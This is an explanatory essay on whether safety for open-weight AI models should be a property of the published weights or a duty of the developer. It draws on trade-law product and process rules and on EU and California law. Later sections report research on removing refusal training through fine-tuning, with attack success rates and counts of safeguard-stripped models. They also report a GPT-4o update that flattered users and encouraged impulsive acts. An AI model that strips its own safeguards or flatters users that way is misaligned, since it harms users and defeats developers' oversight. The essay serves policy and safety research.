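# Open-weight AI models: is safety a property of the published weights or a duty of the developer?

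## Model weights, and the difference between product rules and process rules

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the trained model behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and change it. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released open-weight models, though OpenAI also offers models whose weights it keeps private. Publishing the weights matters for safety because people who hold them can alter any safeguards the developer built in to stop the model from giving harmful help. Lawmakers who want open-weight models to be safe can set requirements for the published weights, or for what the developer does while making the model and before releasing it. Trade lawyers and political scientists call these two options product rules and process rules, and have argued over the choice between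 them for decades, mostly in disputes about fish, steel and cars.

### How training produces weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number on. Large language models have billions of these weights; Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion. The weights start out more or less random and training adjusts them, so no engineer chooses their values.

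In the first and longest stage, pre-training, a program feeds the network text from a huge collection and has it predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). The program compares the prediction with the word that really comes next and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every weight: whether a slightly larger value would have made the prediction better or worse, and by how much. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

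new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

Leading developers repeat this step for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Fine-tuning repeats the same arithmetic on an existing model, with a smaller set of examples. The developer may train the base model on good answers to sample questions, or reward the answers that human graders prefer. Models usually learn to refuse requests for dangerous help at this stage. Anyone who has the weights can continue training from where the developer stopped, given enough computing power and either some examples or a way of scoring answers. They do not need the original training data.

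A model's weights are a very large file that does nothing without hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the big Llama model, at one byte per weight, fills 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. At its original precision of two bytes per weight, it needs at least 810 gigabytes and eleven chips, which cost about $300,000. Fine-tuning all of its weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, though methods that train only a small set of additional numbers need less, and much smaller models run on a personal computer. These costs keep casual users away from the largest models, but they are small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading system from scratch.

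### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

Users of a hosted model reach it through the developer's servers, either on a website or through an API (an interface by which one program sends requests to another), and don't receive the weights. Two of the four leading models that Solaiman and colleagues compared in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were hosted. Their developers paid for storage, hosting and maintenance, and nobody else could run the models on their own machines. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that because the developer controls the interface through which requests pass, it can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce a usage policy.

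Casper and colleagues define open-weight models as those whose weights are publicly available to download. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights to itself but has published those of gpt-oss-120b. At the time of Casper and colleagues' paper, users were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. More than half of all commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) were open-weight in 2025, according to OECD figures in *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. Many people use open-weight models through cloud companies that rent out access to them. These models are still not hosted models in the sense above, because a user who dislikes the restrictions on one company's server can download the weights and run them elsewhere.

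"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though people often use it for any model with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reserves it for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete source code for training and running the system (including the code that filtered the data), and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, but must still describe where those data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them.

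Developers that publish only the weights do not meet that definition. The difference between the two terms is already one between product and process, since the weights are the product of training and the code and data description record how the training was done.

### Rules about goods and rules about making them

A product rule sets the characteristics a good must have when supplied, such as the maximum distance a car may take to stop from a given speed. An inspector can check this with the car, a test track and a tape measure, without visiting the factory. A process rule governs how a producer makes a good or otherwise behaves. A limit on the sulphur dioxide that the car factory may release is a process rule, and testing the car won't show whether the factory complied.

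The same concern can lead to a product rule or a process rule. Air pollution, for example, has led to exhaust limits, which apply to the car, and chimney limits, which apply to the plant. Cooreman (2016) explains in *Addressing global environmental concerns through trade measures* that a process rule may prescribe a particular technology or set a level of emissions and let the manufacturer decide how to meet it. The distinction between product and process rules is therefore different from the distinction between rules about results and rules about methods. Potts (2008), in *The Legality of PPMs under the GATT*, defines process broadly to include any activity involved in bringing a good to market, such as the chemicals a workshop applies to its goods, the way loggers harvested the timber, and even the length of the contracts with the timber suppliers.

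Trade lawyers put production methods that change the finished good in a separate class, called product-related processes or production methods, or more plainly, processes that leave a trace. A rule about a farmer's use of pesticide is on its face a process rule, because it governs conduct, but some of the pesticide may still be on the tomato when a shopper buys it. Production with asbestos fibres is another of Cooreman's examples. Food regulators routinely use rules about such methods to control what is in food by regulating how it is farmed.

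Other production methods do not change the product. Tuna caught in dolphin-friendly nets is the same as tuna caught in nets that drown dolphins, and cement from a factory with unusually low emissions sets like any other cement. A laboratory can test a tomato for residues, but it cannot test tuna to find out whether dolphins were caught with it.

### Why trade lawyers treat the two differently

The distinction became legally important under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law. Article III allows a country to regulate goods on its own market if it treats imports no less favourably than "like" domestic products. Article XI prohibits bans and quotas on imports. Article XX lists grounds for justifying measures that would otherwise breach the treaty, including the protection of animal life and the conservation of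 exhaustible natural resources. A country that challenges a rule under Article III must show discrimination between like products, whereas an import restriction is itself a breach of Article XI, and the importing country must justify it under Article XX.

In the early 1990s the United States admitted tuna only from countries that could show they protected dolphins in a way comparable to its own system. Mexico complained, and in 1991 a GATT panel found that the American rule did not apply to tuna as a product and so could not come under Article III. The panel treated the rule as an import ban and refused to excuse it, because the dolphins were outside American jurisdiction. In 1994 a second panel, hearing a complaint from the European Economic Community, saw no reason why a country could protect only resources within its own territory. It still ruled against the United States, because the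 likeness of two products depended on their physical characteristics, not on how they were produced, and because a country could not use trade measures to force others to change their policies.

The GATT's members never adopted either report, but Cooreman writes that many trade observers have believed ever since that the WTO forbids measures based on processes that leave no trace in the product. Cooreman thinks they are wrong and points to a 1998 dispute over a US ban on shrimp from fleets that did not meet US standards for protecting sea turtles. The WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, held that such a conservation measure fell within the scope of Article XX, which implies that there is no blanket prohibition. But the United States had not defended its ban under Article III, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a production method can make two physically identical products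 "unlike".

The usual argument for separating product rules from process rules is sovereignty. Countries differ in culture, geography and wealth, and on the view Potts describes, each should choose its own production methods without foreign pressure unless a method directly affects people in the importing country. Pesticide on an imported tomato directly affects the people who eat it, whereas working conditions on the farm do not. Developing countries have pressed this argument hard because they fear that rich importers will disguise protectionism as environmental concern, and that demands over labour standards will follow.

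Another argument concerns competition. According to a post on the trade-law blog Regulating for Globalization, WTO tribunals judge likeness by how closely two products compete, considering their properties, uses, customs classification and consumers' tastes. Shoppers who cannot tell which tuna is dolphin-safe cannot act on the difference, so it does not affect how the two compete. A label gives shoppers that information, so labelling requirements about production methods fall under a separate WTO agreement on technical regulations, even where the method leaves no physical trace. Potts also records the more practical objection that customs officers at a port are far from the fishing boat, in both distance and time, and have nothing to inspect.

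Howse and Regan (2000), in *The Product/Process Distinction*, called the line between product and process rules an illusory basis for disciplining countries that act alone. Potts answers the sovereignty argument by saying that processes that leave no trace in the product can still damage things all countries share, which gives the importing country a legitimate interest in them. Potts also does not accept that process rules are especially open to abuse. In 1904 Germany cut its tariff on large dappled mountain cattle, provided they had been reared at least 300 metres above sea level and had grazed for at least a month a year above 800 metres, conditions that Swiss cows met. But a country can discriminate in the same way with a pure product rule, and Potts gives the hypothetical example of a Canadian import ban on all bear meat except that of polar bears. On this view, the better test is whether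 producers everywhere have a real chance to comply.

Howse has also questioned the definition. If buyers care how seals die or how hens live, the production method affects the product's position on the market, so Howse would call the method product-related whether or not it physically changes the product. The Appellate Body could have settled the point in 2014, in a case about the European Union's ban on seal products. The ban responded to public moral concern about cruel hunting and exempted products from hunts by indigenous communities. The Appellate Body said that a production method must have "a sufficient nexus" to a product's characteristics to count as related to them. It did not say what makes a nexus sufficient, or whether the hunter's identity or the hunt's purpose could provide one. Cooreman concludes that nobody can yet say whether a related process must physically alter the good,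 and keeps to the physical test because there is no better guidance.

### Which strict rules spread

Political scientists used the same distinction to ask whether strict rules displace lax ones, or the reverse, when countries trade freely. The pessimistic answer is a "race to the bottom", in which governments cut standards to attract business. This idea is modelled on American company law. A firm may register in any state and trade in all of them, so Delaware won the competition for registration fees as states relaxed their requirements to attract firms.

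Scharpf (1996), in *A New Social Contract?*, argued that the outcome depends on whether a rule concerns the product or the process, using a pair of games between rich and poor members of the European Union. European law lets a member state keep out goods that fail its health and safety standards, so if the members cannot agree on a common product standard, the market breaks up along national lines. Rich countries want a strict common standard and poor countries want a lax one, but each side prefers the other's standard to having none. Scharpf ranks the outcomes from 3 (best) to 1 (worst). A strict standard gives the rich countries 3 and the poor 2, a lax one reverses the numbers, and failure to agree gives everybody 1. Bargaining in such a game is difficult but can end in agreement. The strict countries also have a stronger bargaining position, because the treaty allows them to keep their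 own tougher rules even after the others have settled on a common standard.

Process rules give governments different incentives. Steel from a furnace with expensive filters is indistinguishable from steel from a furnace without them, and no exception in the treaty allows a country to exclude or tax steel made the dirtier way. A government that requires filters raises its own mills' costs but gains no control over foreign mills. Every government is then tempted to loosen its rules even if all would rather keep them, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A binding European agreement could remove the temptation, but Scharpf expected poorer members to block it. Industrial labour costs in Portugal and Greece were then one sixth and one quarter of those in Germany, and firms that survived on low costs could not have afforded to comply with German regulation. A uniformly lax standard would not have suited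 these countries either, because it would have freed their more productive rivals from strict rules.

The optimistic half of this prediction is called the California effect, a term from the political scientist David Vogel's book *Trading Up* (1995). California set strict limits on car exhaust, carmakers had to meet them to sell there, and most other states soon followed. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes how this works across borders. When a rich country with a large market refuses goods that fall short of its standard, foreign exporters redesign their goods to sell there. They would then rather make one version than two, and they want their domestic competitors to bear the same expense. So they lobby for the stricter standard at home, often alongside environmental groups. Vogel and Kagan expect the effect when the rule concerns a product, the strict market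 is large relative to the exporter's own and is its main customer, and the cost of compliance is low compared with the value of access.

Holzinger and Knill, in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, restate the theory in measurable terms. Regulatory competition makes national standards more alike, so their standard deviation shrinks. For process standards that raise production costs, such as sulphur dioxide limits for large power plants, average strictness should also fall. For product standards it should rise, but only if strict countries are entitled to shut out goods that fail their standards, and if firms and governments value a single standard more than the savings from a lax one. Where a country has no such entitlement, Holzinger and Knill expect competition to pull product standards down too.

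On this account, a product rule spreads because a government may turn the goods away at the border. Process rules have lacked that backing largely because of the legal line the tuna panels drew. A process rule that a government could enforce at the border might spread just as well. Vogel and Kagan report such a case from Sebastian Princen's research. The European Community's ban on fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps, a process standard, led to stricter rules in Canada and, to a smaller degree, in the United States. Its ban on hormone-treated beef led to no change in the United States, although it closed an important export market. Princen later attributed the difference to cost, since changing trapping rules was fairly cheap for the Americans and giving up hormones was not.

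The downward half of the prediction has held up poorly. Holzinger and Knill concede that researchers have found no systematic confirmation of a race to the bottom, and one reason may be that environmental compliance is a small part of most firms' costs. The studies that Vogel and Kagan review found that environmental rules had little influence on where companies put their plants, and that urban air improved in China, Brazil and Mexico as trade and investment opened up. Governments may still hold back from rules they would otherwise have passed, though Vogel and Kagan admit that this is hard to measure. European experience fits a milder version of the theory. According to work by Jonathan Golub that they summarise, the European Union's common product standards were close to those of its greenest members, while its process standards often just wrote down what most members were already doing.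 Strict process rules therefore survived, but the market did not spread them to other countries. Even the product standards rose partly through votes and negotiation in Brussels, as well as through the pull of large markets.

Process rules can spread by other means. Governments sign treaties, multinational companies adopt one way of working for all their plants, and firms already under strict state laws lobby for national ones so that their competitors face the same costs. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, goes further and argues that market forces can favour process rules as well as product rules. Bradford's "Brussels effect" is the California effect on a world scale. It requires a large market with capable regulators who set strict rules for something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. It also requires what Bradford calls non-divisibility, which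 means that the law, the technology or the expense prevents a company from working one way for Europe and another way elsewhere. The company then follows the strictest rule in all its markets. On this argument, European privacy and competition law, which govern companies' conduct more than their goods, have changed corporate behaviour in countries that did not change their own laws.

Bradford's examples and Princen's fur traps suggest that the distinction between product and process is a proxy for two more basic facts, whether a government can refuse the good and whether the producer can divide its operations by market. The distinction and these facts lead to the same answer for steel, but they may not for software.

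### When the plant is also the product

In all these cases the means of production is separate from the product. A steelworks keeps its furnace and sends the customer steel. A hosted model roughly fits this pattern, because the developer keeps the weights, which it can change overnight, and sends users only the answers. A developer that publishes the weights gives users the means of production itself. The file they receive is identical to the one the developer trained and tested in-house.

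Every round of training changes a model's weights, so some of the developer's conduct remains in the published product, as pesticide remains on a tomato. Other conduct leaves no trace, since a developer could spend months testing a model for dangerous abilities, or skip the tests, and publish identical weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can also resume the training and may undo what the developer did. This leaves open whether regulators should use a product rule, which would check the weights for safety as an inspector checks a car's brakes, or a process rule, which would govern the developer's conduct as emissions limits govern a factory. It also leaves open how much a safety property in the weights is worth if users can remove it after release.

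## What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A model's weights start out as an internal asset that the developer guards, and a hosted model's weights remain one. When the developer publishes the weights, they also become a finished product that users receive and raw material from which other people can make new models. The developer then loses several ways of keeping the model safe.

### One file, three roles

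Unpublished weights are a business asset, and the developer has commercial and safety reasons to guard them. A thief who copied the file could run the model without paying and without the developer's restrictions.

Published weights are a finished good when the developer supplies them for others to run unchanged. A hospital might download a model and run it on its own computers without ever modifying it. OpenAI's help page for gpt-oss serves such users by directing them to the weights on Hugging Face and to guides for running them locally. Some of those guides also explain how to fine-tune the models, which means using them as raw material.

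A derivative is a model that someone makes by modifying a published one. OpenAI fine-tuned its own gpt-oss models to make two derivatives, the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI did not intend them for chat, but tested how they behave as chatbots because anyone who downloads them could use them that way.

A safeguard that works in the original model can fail in a derivative. If the hospital's model was trained to refuse dangerous requests, it still refuses them. But once a downstream modifier (a person or company, other than the original developer, that makes a derivative) trains the model further, the model's behaviour depends partly on examples the developer never saw. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many such modifiers, in several countries. Any one of them can introduce harmful behaviour, and it becomes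 hard to establish who is accountable for the result.

Users of a hosted model receive only its answers, so the weights are never a good. Inside the company they serve as raw material, because the developer makes each update by training an earlier version further. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends in examples, the developer trains the model on its own servers, and the customer uses the resulting model through an API. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers weakened models' safeguards through such services, so keeping the weights private does not rule out tampering. But the developer can inspect the examples, turn the customer away or delete the altered model, because the file never leaves its servers.

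### Where the duty to guard the weights ends

Two legal texts from 2025 treat weights differently before and after publication. One is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 6, signatories protect their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. They keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the weights, set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, encrypt stored copies and check the backgrounds of staff who could reach the file. A signatory may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same end. The commitment covers a model "until its parameters are made publicly available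 for download or securely deleted". (Parameters, here, are weights.)

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies that train the largest models, and have annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law doesn't define "unreleased", but it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company that offers a model through an API has therefore deployed it, but on the natural reading, the model's weights remain unreleased as long as the company only hosts it.

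The European text puts publication alongside deletion, and in both cases there is no longer a secret to protect. Nobody needs to break into a data centre for a file that anyone can download from Hugging Face, and no company can keep a register of every computer that holds a copy. California's word "unauthorized" also has little meaning for a published model with a permissive licence, such as the Apache 2.0 licence that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, because the licence authorises both copying and modification.

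A developer still has security work to do after it publishes the weights. Users need to know that the file they download is the developer's and not an altered copy uploaded under the same name. The developer can help by publishing a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer also has reason to keep guarding any versions of the model it has not published. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, for example, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy towards biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous it could become.

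A developer that found security expensive could, in theory, end its obligation to secure the weights by publishing them. The Code partly prevents this, because signatories may place a model on the market only after judging its systemic risks acceptable. The developer must then rely on a one-time decision about whether to publish for the protection that security provided before.

Commitment 6 also exempts any model that is less capable than one the public can already download. The exemption is based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Suppose a French company has a model that scores 60 on every relevant test and protects it from theft, and a company elsewhere publishes one that scores 70. A criminal now gains little by stealing the French model, so the Code no longer requires the French company to protect it.

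This exemption makes one company's security obligation depend on what its competitors publish. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by 6 to 12 months. If that gap persisted, a frontier model would qualify for the exemption about a year after its developer finished it. The exemption would also be hard to reverse, because the free model that justified it would remain in circulation.

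The comparison works less well when neither model is better at everything. The French model might score lower overall but contain more information about pathogens, which would give a thief interested in pathogens a reason to steal it. The exemption refers only to the model's "capabilities" and does not say how to weigh one against another. A signatory that took the purpose of the commitment seriously would compare the two models separately for each dangerous use.

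### Which safeguards travel with the file

Suppose a company removes papers on dangerous viruses from the training data for a chatbot called Alder, then trains Alder to refuse requests for help with weapons. On the company's servers, one filter checks each request before it reaches Alder and another checks each answer before the user sees it. Staff look for accounts that keep making suspicious requests. The company can also replace Alder with a corrected version, or withdraw it. The table compares hosting Alder with publishing its weights.

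| Safeguard | Alder as a hosted model | Alder as an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Its effect is in the weights, which users cannot change. | Travels with the file. It has no off switch, but a user can try to train the missing knowledge back in. |
| Refusal training | Its effect is in the weights. Users can try to get round it with clever wording. | Travels with the file. Users can also weaken or remove it by further training. |
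| Input and output filters | Run on the developer's servers. Users cannot switch them off. | Do not travel in the weights. The developer can publish them separately, but the user decides whether to run them. |
| Account monitoring | Stays with the developer, which can suspend an account. | Stays with the developer, and does not reach anyone running their own copy. |
| Updates | The developer changes the model for everybody. | The developer can publish a new version. Each user decides whether to install it. |
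| Withdrawal | The developer can shut the model down. | The developer can remove its own download page. Existing copies still work, and their owners can share them. |

Data filtering and refusal training shape the weights, so their effects remain when the weights are published, and an inspector with only the weights file could test for them.

Filters are programs separate from the model. The software that runs Alder passes each request through one filter before it reaches the model, and passes the model's answer through another. Anyone who controls that software can delete both steps, so Casper and colleagues call such tools valuable to release alongside a model but trivial to disable. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, for example, are filters that a developer has published as weights. If a school installs one next to its chatbot to protect its pupils, whoever runs the chatbot can turn the filter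 off, but the pupils cannot.

Developers often describe a hosted product in a "system card", which covers the model and the protections around it. OpenAI acknowledged this difference by calling its 2025 document the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* instead, because other people will build the systems in which the models run. The card says some of them will need extra safeguards to match the protections of OpenAI's own services. A cloud company that rents out access to Alder could likewise add filters and monitor its customers' accounts, but only while those customers chose to stay.

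Account monitoring is harder to replace. It can catch a user whose questions look innocent one at a time but together amount to a plan, but only if one company sees them all. Nobody can see all the questions put to a model running on thousands of private machines. The Code suggests other sources of information, including software repositories and public forums, but these show only what people choose to post. Casper and colleagues note that researchers also struggle to learn how far open-weight models have spread and what people do with them, so even a careful developer may have little evidence about whether its last release was a mistake.

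### Corrections after release

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to a hosted model within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began sending out the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts. By Sunday the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

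OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable results. Casper and colleagues credit external evaluation with discovering the problem, while OpenAI mentions its own monitoring and user feedback. Either way, the fault became clear only after the update was in wide use, and the company could still act on what it had learned.

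OpenAI's rollback worked because it did not need users' consent. If OpenAI had published those weights, it could have released a corrected version just as quickly and urged everyone to switch. Many users would have switched, but people may enjoy sycophancy, as the favourable trial suggests, and some of those it harmed most might have kept the old version.

OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 knowing that it would have no such remedy. It warned in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or cause harm, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Nothing has forced OpenAI to attempt a recall of gpt-oss, so the contrast with GPT-4o, where the company did act, rests on what it would be unable to do.

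In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the open-weight model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Microsoft noticed its mistake far sooner than OpenAI noticed the fault in GPT-4o, but 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

File-sharing networks make withdrawal even harder. A website called Pirate Face distributes open models as torrents. People who download a torrent also share pieces of the file with others, so there is no central server to shut down. The site advertises that its links "can never be taken down". A torrent does become unavailable if everyone stops sharing it, but a few committed enthusiasts would be enough to keep a popular model available.

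Withdrawal can still reduce harm. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it, even though existing copies survive. This matters most for very large models, which few people can run at home. A takedown also stops casual users from coming across the file. It does least to stop people who already have the model or are willing to look for a copy.

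The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the steps a signatory should take, as necessary, if a model's systemic risks turn out to be unacceptable. A company can comply fully for a model it hosts, but if it has published the weights, it can take down its own download page and ask other websites to do the same, and still have difficulty reaching everyone who has a copy. Car makers have the same difficulty when they recall a faulty brake, but drivers usually want working brakes, whereas some people who have a dangerous model want it because it is dangerous.

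Publishing weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay it. Both the Code and Casper and colleagues describe staged release, in which the developer first offers limited access, watches how people use the model and publishes the weights later, if at all. If OpenAI had planned to publish the weights of the April version of GPT-4o, a few days of hosting the model would have exposed the problem first. Staging works less well for harms that appear only after people modify the model, because users of a hosted version cannot modify the weights freely.

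### Leaks, gated downloads and models supplied both ways

Weights can become public against the developer's wishes. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and soon afterwards someone leaked the weights to the online forum 4chan. Fortune (2023) reported that the leak had intensified the debate over whether companies should open their models to outside scrutiny or keep them closed. After a leak, strangers can run the model and make derivatives from it as if the developer had published it. But the developer may not have prepared the model for public release. For example, the developer of a hosted model might rely mainly on filters and account monitoring, which a thief would not get by copying the weights.

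Commitment 6 does not specify who must make the weights publicly available for the obligation to end. Read literally, the obligation ends even if a thief uploads them. That makes sense technically, since the weights are no longer secret, but it would be strange to treat the company as having fulfilled a commitment it had just failed to keep. The Code instructs signatories to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which supports treating the leak as a possible breach. The exemption raises a similar problem, because the public can also download a leaked model. A single theft from a leading company might therefore relieve many weaker competitors of their obligation to guard their models.

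California's law gives leaks less attention. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, generally within 15 days of discovering them. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer therefore doesn't have to report a theft on that ground until someone has been hurt or killed, and by then copies may have spread too widely for a report to help contain them.

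In January 2024, a model that the French company Mistral had built from Meta's published Llama 2 weights leaked online. Mistral had given the model to selected customers for early testing, and according to The Decoder, an employee of one of those customers released a copy. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and said the copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning that someone had rounded its weights to make the file smaller. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help trace where a copy came from, but it doesn't let the developer recall the copy. Mistral appeared to have no plans to remove the model from Hugging Face.

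Gated downloads lie between hosting and publication: the developer lets people download the weights only after they accept a licence, prove who they are or describe their project. If anyone can get access by ticking a box, this hardly differs from publication. If the developer instead approves twenty universities, it knows who holds the file and can require each of them to protect it. Guarding the weights still has a purpose in that case, because they remain secret from everyone else even though the universities can use them and build on them.

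The legal texts do not clearly classify this arrangement. Twenty approved universities are not obviously "the public", so Commitment 6 would probably still apply. Under California's law, the developer has deployed the model unless it shared the weights mainly so that others could help develop or evaluate it, but it is unclear whether the developer has "released" them. Gated access is also a weaker safeguard than account monitoring, because the developer checks people only once, before they receive the file, and cannot observe what they do afterwards. Access to LLaMA was gated, and one careless or disloyal recipient was enough for the weights to leak.

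Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and also ran the models on AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. In October 2025 the US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented sexual misconduct allegations about her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio and said it had built the model for developers and researchers, not for consumers or factual questions, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to VentureBeat, Google said it removed the model "to prevent confusion" and kept it available through its API. Developers could also still download the weights, as Whitwam noted in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* (2025).

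In a letter to Google's chief executive that November, Blackburn (2025) said more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma and rejected the claim that removing it from AI Studio was enough. That figure may count downloads rather than people, who would be fewer, but her objection does not depend on it. Google had removed one way to access the model and left others available. It could still filter, monitor or correct the copies on its own servers, but not those on other people's machines.

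The three roles therefore belong to particular copies of the weights. Gemma belongs in the table's hosted column when it runs on Google's servers and in the other column when it runs on a student's laptop. Which copy matters more depends on the harm. Someone who types a question about a senator into a website is unlikely to install a model at home if the website disappears, so Google's decision probably did prevent some false accusations. Someone planning serious misuse would download the weights instead.

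## Removing safeguards by further training, and training meant to prevent it

Refusal training is the main safeguard that developers build into open-weight models. Users can undo it with a small amount of further training, because refusal training changes how a model responds to dangerous requests much more than it changes what the model knows. Since about 2023, researchers have been looking for safeguards that withstand further training. These safeguards have often held up in the researchers' own tests, but outsiders who repeated the tests have mostly been able to break them.

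### Why refusals are easy to undo

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested two families of small chat models and their base models on 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama 2 chat model began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. But when the researchers made the base model begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who apologise and decline do not usually go on to give instructions. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

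The researchers then checked whether safety training works this way. For each word in a set of harmful answers, they measured how far the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's. The two differed greatly over the first few words and much less after that. Safety training therefore did little to stop a reply that had already started as a harmful answer, and the chat models continued such replies harmfully more than half the time.

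Qi, Panda and colleagues blame the training examples. People who write sample answers don't write ones that start to explain how to commit a burglary and then stop. When a developer instead rewards the model for good replies, it scores the model's own replies. Almost all of those open with a refusal, so the developer rarely penalises the model for what it would have said after a bad start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem further back, to the way language models write. Each word has to fit the words before it, so a reply tends to continue as it began.

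Studies of the network's internal activity also suggest that removing refusals takes few changes, and that the knowledge behind them remains. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites Du and colleagues' finding that training after the base stage changed the internal pattern associated with refusing but kept the model's representations of knowledge. In another study it reviews, as few as 5% of neurons accounted for more than 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour.

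A small amount of fine-tuning can greatly weaken a model's safeguards. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples. Before the training, it gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test instructions. That rose to 22% after two training steps, 76% after four, and 88% after six. The training changed the opening words of the model's replies the most.

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is weak by present standards. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, though it cites the 2024 paper for this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, gives much the same warning about open models in general as OpenAI gave about gpt-oss.

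### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. Tse and colleagues list this among the accident risks of open models and note that it happens with common datasets. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a chat model on several thousand discharge letters so that it writes them in the house style. Although the letters contain nothing dangerous, the resulting model may refuse fewer harmful requests than the original, and the hospital will not find out unless it repeats the safety tests.

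Shallow safety training probably explains much of this. In the hospital's examples, the model always does what the user asks. Training on each example makes the model slightly more likely to begin a reply by complying, and the safeguard depends on those opening words. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that the same weakness underlies both deliberate and accidental damage, although they analysed deliberate damage in more detail.

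They also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how far the model's first few words can change, and it reduced the damage. But the person doing the fine-tuning has to use it, and a developer that has published its weights can only recommend it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that defences that work during fine-tuning, or repair the model afterwards, presuppose central control. For open weights, the developer has to build in the protection before release.

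### How many models have lost their safeguards

In July 2026, Hugging Face was hosting more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer. The platform had taken down one model that its maker advertised for cyberattacks but left many others up. The count is rough because it misses models whose makers did not label them and can include several copies of the same model.

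In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the research group 10a Labs tried to separate original models from copies. It searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and had an AI model sort the results. It counted 3,471 original models whose makers had intentionally weakened the safety behaviour, and 8,164 compressed copies that other people had made so that the models would run on ordinary computers. Makers produced about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when someone released a tool that automated most of the work. The rate then rose to about 338 a month.

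An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on the site, or a little under 2%. That is far more than 10a Labs' count of originals, even though the study covers an earlier period, so the two studies evidently used different criteria and their totals cannot be compared to show a trend. Each study did find growth within its own data, and in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* the number of new models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

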